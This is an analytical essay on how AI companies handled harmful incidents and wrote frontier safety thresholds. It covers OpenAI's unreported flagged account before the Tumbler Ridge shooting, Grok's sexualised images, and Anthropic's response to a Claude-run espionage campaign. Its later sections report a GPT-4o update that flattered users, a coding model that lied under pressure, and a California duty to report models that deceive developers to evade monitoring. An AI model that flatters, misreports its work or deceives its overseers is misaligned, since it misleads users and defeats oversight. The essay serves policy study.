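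O'Leary (2026) wrote in her February letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, that human reviewers had considered referring the user to police as well as banning them, but had seen no "credible and imminent planning".

The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. On 10 February 2026, she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. She also injured about two dozen people. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public.

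The ban therefore achieved little, and it may have made the danger harder to see. While the first account was open, reviewers could have noticed if the conversations became more specific. After the ban, the user continued on an account that nobody at OpenAI had connected to her. Leaving the first account open would have been hard to defend, because the company would have knowingly served someone it suspected of violent intent. But when a company bans such a person without telling anyone, it loses the ability to monitor them on that account, and nobody else has been alerted to the risk.

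It is uncertain whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that police had already visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. The chats might have led police to take the risk more seriously, or only to make one more visit.

### Did the threshold decide the case, or the people applying it?

Perhaps the staff recognised the danger but a written threshold stopped the company from acting on it. O'Leary's description of the later changes gives this some support, since OpenAI made its criteria more flexible because a user might not discuss "the target, means, and timing" of an attack. That suggests reviewers had been looking for those details, at least as a rough checklist. Someone who wrote about violence for days without mentioning a place or a date could fall short of those criteria and still alarm an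 experienced investigator.

The word "imminent" is also restrictive. The attack came almost eight months after the flag, so if the people who opposed a referral thought that nothing was about to happen, they were right. A reviewer could have applied the term correctly, in its ordinary sense, and still missed the attack.

Alternatively, the threshold was a broad standard and the leaders applied it badly. OpenAI's later use of the wording supports this reading. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, OpenAI promised to notify police of an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which is nearly the same as the old phrase. Yet two months earlier, O'Leary had written that the company would now refer to police the account it had banned in June 2025. If nearly the same wording can support opposite decisions about the same account, it can't have determined the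 original decision.

The second explanation fits the evidence better, though not completely. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its internal criteria, which may have been much closer to a rule than the public phrase was. Staff may have started with a broad standard, turned it into a checklist to save time, and then treated the checklist as the standard.

The threshold wasn't much of a public commitment either. In late August 2025, about two months after the ban, Al-Sibai reported as news in Futurism that OpenAI might report users to the police. OpenAI then said it "may refer" a case involving an imminent threat. By April 2026 its wording was "we notify law enforcement". OpenAI had therefore committed more firmly to notifying the police but loosened the criteria for doing so, and more now depends on how its reviewers assess the risk.

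The looser criteria were apparently in place before the shooting, but O'Leary didn't mention any review of accounts that had fallen just short of the old ones. An institution that changes a threshold can reopen earlier cases that nearly met the old one. This case would have been an obvious candidate because a dozen employees had debated it.

### Who made the decision?

The families and witnesses suing OpenAI blame the people who decided not to tell the police, rather than the wording of the company's rules. They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police. Thirty complaints filed on 2 September 2026 also allege that the investigators were overruled by the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead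 of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that one complaint makes this allegation "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but can't yet prove it.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in these decisions.

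The plaintiffs' account also differs from The Wall Street Journal's, in which some employees wanted to call the police and others evidently did not. If the plaintiffs are right, the decision was self-interested, but the newspaper's account is also consistent with an honest mistake. The court has not decided which account is true.

Under Kwon's version, the company alone still makes the decision. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now helps run a nonprofit that studies AI risks, told Bond that this was the underlying problem, because only people who profit from the product examine its safety systems.

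### What a looser test costs

The downside of a more flexible test depends on how rare real attackers are among the people reviewers examine, though such a test looks like an obvious improvement after a shooting. In an invented example, reviewers look at 10,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 5 belong to people who will carry out an attack. With a strict test, reviewers identify 40% of the attackers and wrongly refer 0.2% of everyone else, while with a flexible test they identify 80% of the attackers and wrongly refer 8% of everyone else.

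| | Strict test | Flexible test |
|---|---|---|
| People referred to police | 22 | 804 |
| Attackers among them | 2 | 4 |
| Other people among them | 20 | 800 |
| Attackers missed | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that a referred person is an attacker | 1 in 11 | 1 in 201 |

With the flexible test, the company finds two more attackers but also refers to police another 780 people who would have hurt nobody, or 390 for each extra attacker. Many people would accept that if it reliably saved a classroom of children, but police may not stop every attacker they hear about. If they stop one in four, referring the two extra attackers prevents half an attack on average, which means 1,560 needless referrals for each attack prevented.

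Police time is also limited, which can make the flexible test less effective than the strict one. Suppose officers can investigate 200 referrals properly. Under the strict test, they investigate all 22 and reach both attackers. Under the flexible test, if they choose cases at random, they reach one of the four attackers on average.

Police wouldn't choose cases at random, though, because they can check their own records and see who has access to guns. In Tumbler Ridge, the earlier visits to the home and the removal of guns would probably have raised the case's priority. This is the best argument for referring people even when the company is unsure about them, because neither OpenAI, which had the chats, nor the police, who had the history, could assess the two together.

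OpenAI also changed who assesses the cases, which may matter more than the flexible criteria. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. If these experts cleared 600 of the 800 harmless people in the example and none of the attackers, the company would refer 204 people, and 1 in 51 would be an attacker. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its experts are that good. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many people the company refers and how often police find a serious threat.

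O'Leary promised "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation. There seems to be no comparable public figure for referrals over violence. Child-exploitation reports are easier to govern by rule, because American law requires companies to report apparent abuse images and a reviewer can look at the image. For violence, a reviewer has to infer what the user intends.

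### Privacy and needless police contact

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress families may suffer when police get involved unnecessarily. In the invented example, the 800 harmless people might include novelists, teenagers showing off, and people frightened by their own violent thoughts. A visit from armed officers can itself endanger someone in a mental-health crisis.

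A mistaken referral is also harder to undo than a mistaken ban. OpenAI lets people appeal against bans, and it can restore an account quickly. But someone may learn of a referral only when the police arrive, and the company can't take back information that officers have already read.

Al-Sibai described how strongly users objected when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might report them. Six months later, the company faced greater anger for not having reported one. Its users and the public therefore want different thresholds for reporting, although many people belong to both groups. If fear of being reported leads troubled users to confide less or switch to a chatbot that nobody monitors, reviewers will have fewer warnings.

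Geist (2026) warns that holding chatbot companies liable for not reporting private conversations would undermine privacy and encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The incentives support this concern. Families who lose a child can bring a lawsuit that attracts worldwide attention, while most of the 800 people would never sue and many would not know whom to blame. Before Tumbler Ridge, a company usually risked less by staying silent. If courts now impose heavy damages for failing to report, companies will have a selfish reason to report almost anyone.

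Police often cannot begin investigating until a company alerts them. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) says the company may disclose a user's data without a court order if it has a "good faith belief" that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. This standard is arguably easier to meet than "credible and imminent planning", because it depends on what the company honestly believes. But the police have to ask first, and in June 2025 they had no reason to ask about this user's chats.

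### Courts and governments

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April 2026 for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported. That month, the families of seven victims sued the company and Altman.

When 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September, Eby blamed OpenAI for withdrawing from mediation, according to *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026). OpenAI asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the company's argument that the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools.

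The province nevertheless brought its own case in San Francisco on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report. If it wins, a judge could shape the referral criteria. Days later, the province's attorney general said she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

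On 3 December, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's chat logs be released on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and the continuing police investigation. Neither the police nor the province had asked the court to keep the logs secret, and the province wanted them released.

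The logs should let outsiders compare what the reviewers saw with what they decided, though readers will already know what happened afterwards. The logs may also shift attention away from the referral. Corley said a central issue was how ChatGPT replied to a user who identified herself as a minor with mental-health problems. If the model encouraged her, OpenAI had a chance to prevent harm well before anyone considered calling the police.

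### Anthropic and the espionage campaign

Anthropic had an easier decision in September 2025, when its staff noticed suspicious use of Claude. Over about ten days, they investigated how far the activity went, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. In findings published on 13 November, the company attributed the campaign to a group backed by the Chinese state, which had tried to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in only for a handful of important decisions.

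Anthropic already prohibited hacking, so its staff could close the accounts under a general conduct rule, even though nobody had previously reported an espionage campaign run largely by AI. The company apparently used its judgement to decide whom to tell and whether to publish.

Anthropic's staff didn't have to predict anything, because the break-ins were already happening. They were also warning victims, while OpenAI would have been reporting a suspect. A false warning to a bank that spies have targeted it wastes a few days of its security team's time, but a teenager wrongly reported to the police for planning a shooting may suffer for years. A company can therefore use a much lower threshold for warning victims than for reporting suspects, and Anthropic's quick response is weak evidence of how it would have handled the Tumbler Ridge account.

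Anthropic also had mixed reasons to publish. Admitting that spies had misused its product was embarrassing, but the report also advertised how capable the product was, and Anthropic argued that defenders needed the same abilities. The company decided whether to release evidence and how much, and some security researchers complained that the report left out the technical traces that would have let others check its claims or look for the same attackers.

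### Grok and sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, people on the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children.

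xAI, which owns X, already prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. The ban on pornography might not have covered a picture of a woman in a bikini, which is the kind of doubtful case that Hart described. The ban concerning children was clear, but Grok produced such images anyway. xAI had a written rule for its users and a product that helped them break it.

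In early January, X first warned users that it would treat people who made illegal content with Grok like people who uploaded such content. On 9 January, it limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, but non-subscribers could still use them in Grok's separate app. It waited until 14 January to announce a block that would stop everyone on X, including subscribers, from using Grok to put real people into revealing clothing.

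By then, governments had intervened. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on the day of the wider block, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. Government pressure seems to have mattered, because xAI's first remedy had been to charge for the feature, and Indonesia and Malaysia restored access only after X offered better safeguards. But public criticism was also intense, and xAI might have acted without the governments.

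Waiting for individual judgements made least sense in this case. At the estimated rate, Grok was producing about 270,000 sexualised images a day, more than any team could review. xAI also didn't need to know what any user intended, because it could stop the model from making the images. If xAI had committed in advance to switching off the editing tool as soon as staff confirmed that it was sexualising children, that rule could have worked within hours, though it would also have blocked some harmless picture editing. OpenAI had no equivalent option, because closing a person's account doesn't stop them from getting a gun.

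### How the three responses compare

| Yardstick | OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge | Anthropic and the espionage campaign | xAI and Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ban in the month of the flag; police contacted only after the shooting | About ten days to investigate, ban and notify; two months to publish | About two weeks before a block for all users on X |
| False positives and misses | One disastrous miss; wrongful referrals unknown | No known false positives; a few break-ins succeeded | Enormous numbers of misses |
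| Consistency | Unknown; the same account would now get the opposite decision | Only one case | Poor; subscribers kept access after others lost it |
| Acceptance | Staff disagreed; victims and the province sued | Little public opposition to the action, some to the lack of evidence | Governments blocked or investigated the service |
| Resistance to self-interest | Disputed in court | Fairly good, though publicity also helped the company | Poor |
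| How long it lasted | OpenAI loosened its criteria within months | No known rewrite | Restrictions changed twice in a week |

Anthropic did best on nearly every measure, but it had the easiest case and wrote the main account of its own response. OpenAI's decision became public because people described it to The Wall Street Journal, and Grok's images were on a public website. If a company quietly decides not to report a user and no harm follows, there is no public record to compare.

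The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy proposes to fix part of this by bringing chatbots under Canada's planned online harms law. Companies would have to disclose their thresholds for involving the police, assess the risks their products pose and publish plans to reduce them. Outsiders could then challenge wording such as "imminent" before someone died. But a company that published its full criteria would also show would-be attackers what to leave out of their chats. A private check like the one Stack Overflow's staff have on moderators would avoid this. A regulator could inspect OpenAI's criteria and a sample of its decisions in confidence, including decisions not to call the police.

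## What do frontier safety policies fix in advance, and have their triggers worked?

OpenAI keeps most of its criteria for calling the police private, but it and other leading AI companies have published frontier safety policies that set out when they will hold back a dangerous model. These policies are the industry's closest equivalent to precommitted rules, and real cases have now tested several of their triggers.

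### The if-then commitment

Frontier safety policies are based on if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that it will delay the model's release or development if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank.

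Karnofsky's main example concerned weapons of mass destruction. The "if" part, which he called a tripwire, was a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing such a weapon. Under the "then" part, the developer could release the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get this help. It also had to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't release the model or even store it.

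People could accept this promise whether they expected such a model soon or never, because it requires little beyond testing if the model never arrives.

It is hard to tell when a model has reached the tripwire. The most direct experiment would be to give novices a model and see whether they could build a weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it. Karnofsky described substitutes, including laboratory trials with harmless organisms and simple question-and-answer tests. Most developers used the question-and-answer tests. These can show that a model knows too little basic biology to coach a terrorist, but a model that answers every question may still be a poor coach.

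Better trials can be inconclusive too. If 20 volunteers attempt a harmless stand-in task with a model's help and none succeeds, the result is still consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%, by the calculation applied earlier to NeurIPS's detector. As models improve, a developer may therefore spend a long time unable to show either that a model is dangerous or that it is safe. Karnofsky proposed leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous capability.

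### What four companies wrote down

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the policies had capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

The table below shows four of them. The Anthropic column is based on version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the newest version on 2 December. The other columns are based on the 2025 versions that METR compared.

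| Clause | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four thresholds, covering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research | "High" or "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment | Scores on benchmarks for malicious use and loss of control |
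| Evidence required | A reasoned determination, without fixed tests | Capability tests and expert judgement | Tests meant to give early warning | Benchmark results |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal review bodies | Staff responsible for each risk |
| Who may override or relax | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision that relies heavily on rivals' risks | Board committee can reverse decisions; company may relax safeguards if a rival releases a similar model | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company |
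| How the text changes | Board approves, after consulting the Trust | Company leaders approve, after the advisory group's review | Company revises it | Company revises it |
| What the company publishes | Redacted risk reports every three to six months | Findings with major releases | Model cards and safety reports | Model cards |

(A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.)

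xAI's policy looks the most like a set of precommitted rules because it relies on numbers. But METR's comparison found no conditions in it for halting development, no timetable for testing, and no stated intention to draw out a model's full abilities during tests. A company that doesn't try hard to get dangerous answers from a model may record a reassuring score. xAI also described its thresholds and procedures as ones it "may utilize".

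OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the release of a model with a High capability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For a Critical capability, it requires such safeguards during development too. A critic argued in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this "isn't much of a commitment" because the company generally didn't specify how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked.

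The framework also contains an escape clause. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Previously, it had ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the rival's release had changed the risk, and to acknowledge publicly any use of the clause. These conditions make the clause harder to use, though OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

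### Safeguards without proof of danger

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had not used before. They included software to block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic used them because it could not rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model could do so.

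The policy's wording made this possible. The first version, in 2023, relied on tests that Anthropic specified beforehand. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make a case that each model was far enough from the threshold. Uncertainty then became a reason to apply safeguards, much as it is with Karnofsky's buffer. If the policy had required safeguards only when a model was proven dangerous, Anthropic could have released Claude Opus 4 without them.

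The trigger worked, but this was an easy test. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic could activate them and release the model the same day. If the safeguards had turned out to be unnecessary, they would only have inconvenienced some biologists with legitimate questions, and Anthropic could exempt trusted users. We can't tell from this case whether the company would have delayed a finished model for months if the safeguards had not been ready.

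Anthropic had also changed what ASL-3 required. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect eight days before the release, no longer required security that could stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. The previous version had excluded only insiders working for a highly sophisticated state. Anthropic reasoned that a weapons catastrophe was more likely to come from many users getting around the model's restrictions than from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but when a company narrows a standard just before it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether its analysis improved or it was going to miss the original target.

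A few months later, Anthropic found it difficult to rule out that a model had crossed a second threshold, for AI that can do AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for each new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one that day.

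OpenAI applied similar reasoning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, after reaching that conclusion only the night before. The trigger worked quickly as a warning, but the phrase "sufficiently minimize" is little help to outsiders judging whether OpenAI's safeguards were then good enough.

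### The honesty limit that didn't cover a coding model

xAI's policy of August 2025 included a limit based on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether a model lies under pressure. Testers first ask the model neutral questions to find out what it treats as true. They then give it a reason to say something else, such as an instruction to protect a company's reputation, and check whether it contradicts its earlier answer. xAI committed itself to keeping the rate of dishonest answers below 50%.

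xAI's coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, reportedly gave dishonest answers 71.9% of the time. xAI released it anyway that month, reportedly because xAI reasoned that its limit on dishonest answers didn't cover a model intended for coding.

The score of 71.9% was clearly above the 50% limit, so the failure was in the limit's scope. xAI's reason has some merit, because most programmers don't ask a coding assistant to defend a company's reputation. But they do ask whether their code passed its tests, and a model that lies under pressure may falsely tell them it did. If xAI thought coding models needed a different limit, it could have written one beforehand. A limit doesn't protect outsiders if a company can announce an exemption along with a bad score, because the company can find a special purpose for almost any model.

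The limit was also lenient, since a general chatbot could lie in 49 of every 100 such tests and still comply. A numerical threshold reduces arguments about whether a model has crossed it, but the company can choose a number that hardly constrains it.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's original policy was much more demanding. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did.

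Anthropic's main reason was that one company can't control the overall risk. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Whether this argument works depends on how much influence a company would lose by pausing. Suppose four developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses and removes its point, the total risk rises only if the other three together add more than one point because they have lost a good example or useful research. That is possible, but Anthropic's policy gives no estimate. The company is also a poor judge of its own influence, because it profits from continuing.

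Anthropic's second reason for the rewrite was that it had come to consider the earlier versions' lists of safeguards that future models would need "overly rigid". It now recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe, without fixing in advance which tests or controls the argument must rely on. This could accommodate dangers that nobody has foreseen, but Anthropic concedes in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument.

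Critics objected most strongly to Anthropic making its unconditional promise to pause conditional. They had expected the company to revise its thresholds and safeguards as it learned more, as it had said it would, but they had understood the promise to pause to apply whatever competitors did. They argued that if Anthropic had always meant the promise to depend on competitors, it could have written that in 2023, when it already had rivals.

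The new policy has three main replacements. One is a public roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets and not "hard commitments". Another is a regular risk report, in which it must explain why it thinks a model's benefits justify its risks. It also made promises that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.
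- If there is strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such a case, it will delay as needed to match their safety.

Neither promise applies when a reckless competitor is close behind, which is when the temptation to cut corners is strongest. Whether either promise applies also depends on evidence about other companies' models, and Anthropic expects that it will often have too little to tell. The old promise mainly required the company to know about its own models and safeguards.

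The policy has an escape clause that lets Anthropic justify going ahead mainly by arguing that its models add little to the danger already coming from others, but it sets conditions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then both approve the risk report. The company must also publish its reasoning about competitors, subject to redactions, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

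The old promise failed because Anthropic amended it. Its wording was clear enough that critics noticed the change at once, and no model had exposed a gap in what it covered. Kydland and Prescott wanted rules to be slow to change, but Anthropic's board can approve a new version that takes effect the day the company publishes it. Withdrawing the promise before having to act on it was more candid than breaking it in a crisis, but nobody will now learn whether Anthropic would have kept it.

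### When is AI research moving twice as fast?

The new policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research was soon tested. Anthropic had set this threshold because faster research could bring on all the other dangers before anyone was ready. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold is also met if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly explains much of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress.

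Doubling the pace here means fitting two years of progress into one. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, the yearly improvement is ninefold. At twice the pace, it would be 9 × 9, or 81 times.

Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it on 8 July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. For example, it wouldn't be met if AI tools doubled the pace while a chip shortage halved it. Anthropic said it wanted to detect runaway acceleration, and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

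METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as they stood a week later, on 15 July. Anthropic's public report, issued in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR also saw the private version and calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

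METR also published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which most of the team thought that Anthropic was now improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the main statistical estimate was 1.9, but that other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An unusually slow period before late 2025 could also have made the later speed-up look bigger. The trigger specified a precise number, but the evidence couldn't show whether the company was above or below it.

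Outsiders couldn't check the evidence because Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company said these details could help other developers go faster. That is a serious reason when the danger is fast progress, but the redactions also protect a commercial advantage. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

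On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this, which is sensible because benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. On 2 November, the company had admitted that it noticed a significant acceleration in the past only after it had happened.

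It is less clear what crossing the threshold obliged Anthropic to do. The policy lists plans, including ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. The company said it was still "evaluating the implications". Its promises to delay, and its minimum requirement for outside review, apply to a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. But the day before the filing, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have crossed it. So the company as a whole had met the threshold, but it hadn't publicly identified a model that did. The promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead also covers a model it will "imminently develop", so someone has to judge what counts as imminent.

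On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the new measures as voluntary and unilateral. Anthropic had thus held back models at its own discretion nine months after dropping its promise to pause. This counts against the simplest prediction from time inconsistency, that a company will always decide against pausing once it has paid for a model.

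But a pause in releases is narrower than the old promise, which also covered development. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The research threshold mainly concerns what models do inside the company, where they can help build their successors without being released to customers. Anthropic can also end the pause whenever it likes, because no published rule sets the conditions for ending it.

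### Reporting duties that companies can't rewrite

Lawmakers have added triggers of their own, which start a deadline for telling the authorities about an incident.

| Law or code | What a developer must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
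| New York's RAISE Act | A safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary for companies to sign; European Commission's power to enforce the underlying law dates from August 2026 |

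These triggers apply only after something has happened, whereas a capability threshold is meant to prompt action beforehand. Some are also narrow. SB 53, for example, covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which it defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would almost certainly not have met that definition.

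One Californian trigger applies to a model's own behaviour. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Staff might find the deception in a log, but deciding whether it shows such an increase in risk takes judgement, and the developer makes that judgement first. The deadline also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, and a deceptive model might prevent that discovery.

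In May 2026, OpenAI kept its *Preparedness Framework* as the basis of its approach and added a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets legal requirements, including how it detects, investigates and reports critical incidents. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Readers have to compare a company's documents to distinguish what it must do from what it has chosen to do.

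To prevent vague or outdated thresholds, the EU Code requires companies that sign it to define measurable thresholds for each serious risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A company whose model reaches the highest threshold must therefore define another. Anthropic's experience with the research threshold suggests that measurability will be the harder requirement to meet.

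SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company now exempted a model from its own published limit, as xAI reportedly did in 2025, California's attorney general could ask whether the framework allowed the exemption. But the law would not have stopped Anthropic's rewrite, because a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

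## What did AI companies do when a model misbehaved in a way no policy had named?

Frontier safety policies mostly set thresholds for dangers their drafters could describe, such as help with biological weapons. In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also had to deal with models that flattered users, broke into real organisations, or gave false accounts of their own work. The published thresholds didn't settle what to do in these cases, so staff mostly had to use their judgement. Both companies later described their decisions in some detail, but rarely named the people who made them.

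### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, or too agreeable. It flattered people, and it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before the release, OpenAI had run automated tests and tried the update on a small number of users, and both sets of results looked good. But some of the expert testers who talk at length to each new model thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back and decided to release it because the users who tried it had liked it.

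OpenAI already had a written norm against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, had an entire section on avoiding it. But none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and the tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress.

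The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the flattery worse. Users' liking for flattery therefore helped cause the problem and also made the trial results look good. The testers' doubts were valuable because they didn't depend on what users liked.

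OpenAI acted quickly once the update was out. Staff spent two days watching how people used it and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night they changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days' exposure could affect many people.

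OpenAI now says the release was "the wrong call", but one case can't show how far a company should trust its testers' instincts. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and that testers have doubts about 4 of those 5 and about 19 of the 95 good ones. Then 19 of their 23 warnings would be false alarms. Cancelling an update because of such a warning would usually be a mistake, but delaying it for another week of checks might not be. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so if testers wrongly doubted one good update in five, needless delays would add up to roughly a week a year.

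After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It would act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even if other results looked good. This promise can cover faults that nobody has written a test for, but the standard is broad, so someone still has to decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch.

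### Claude's attacks on real companies

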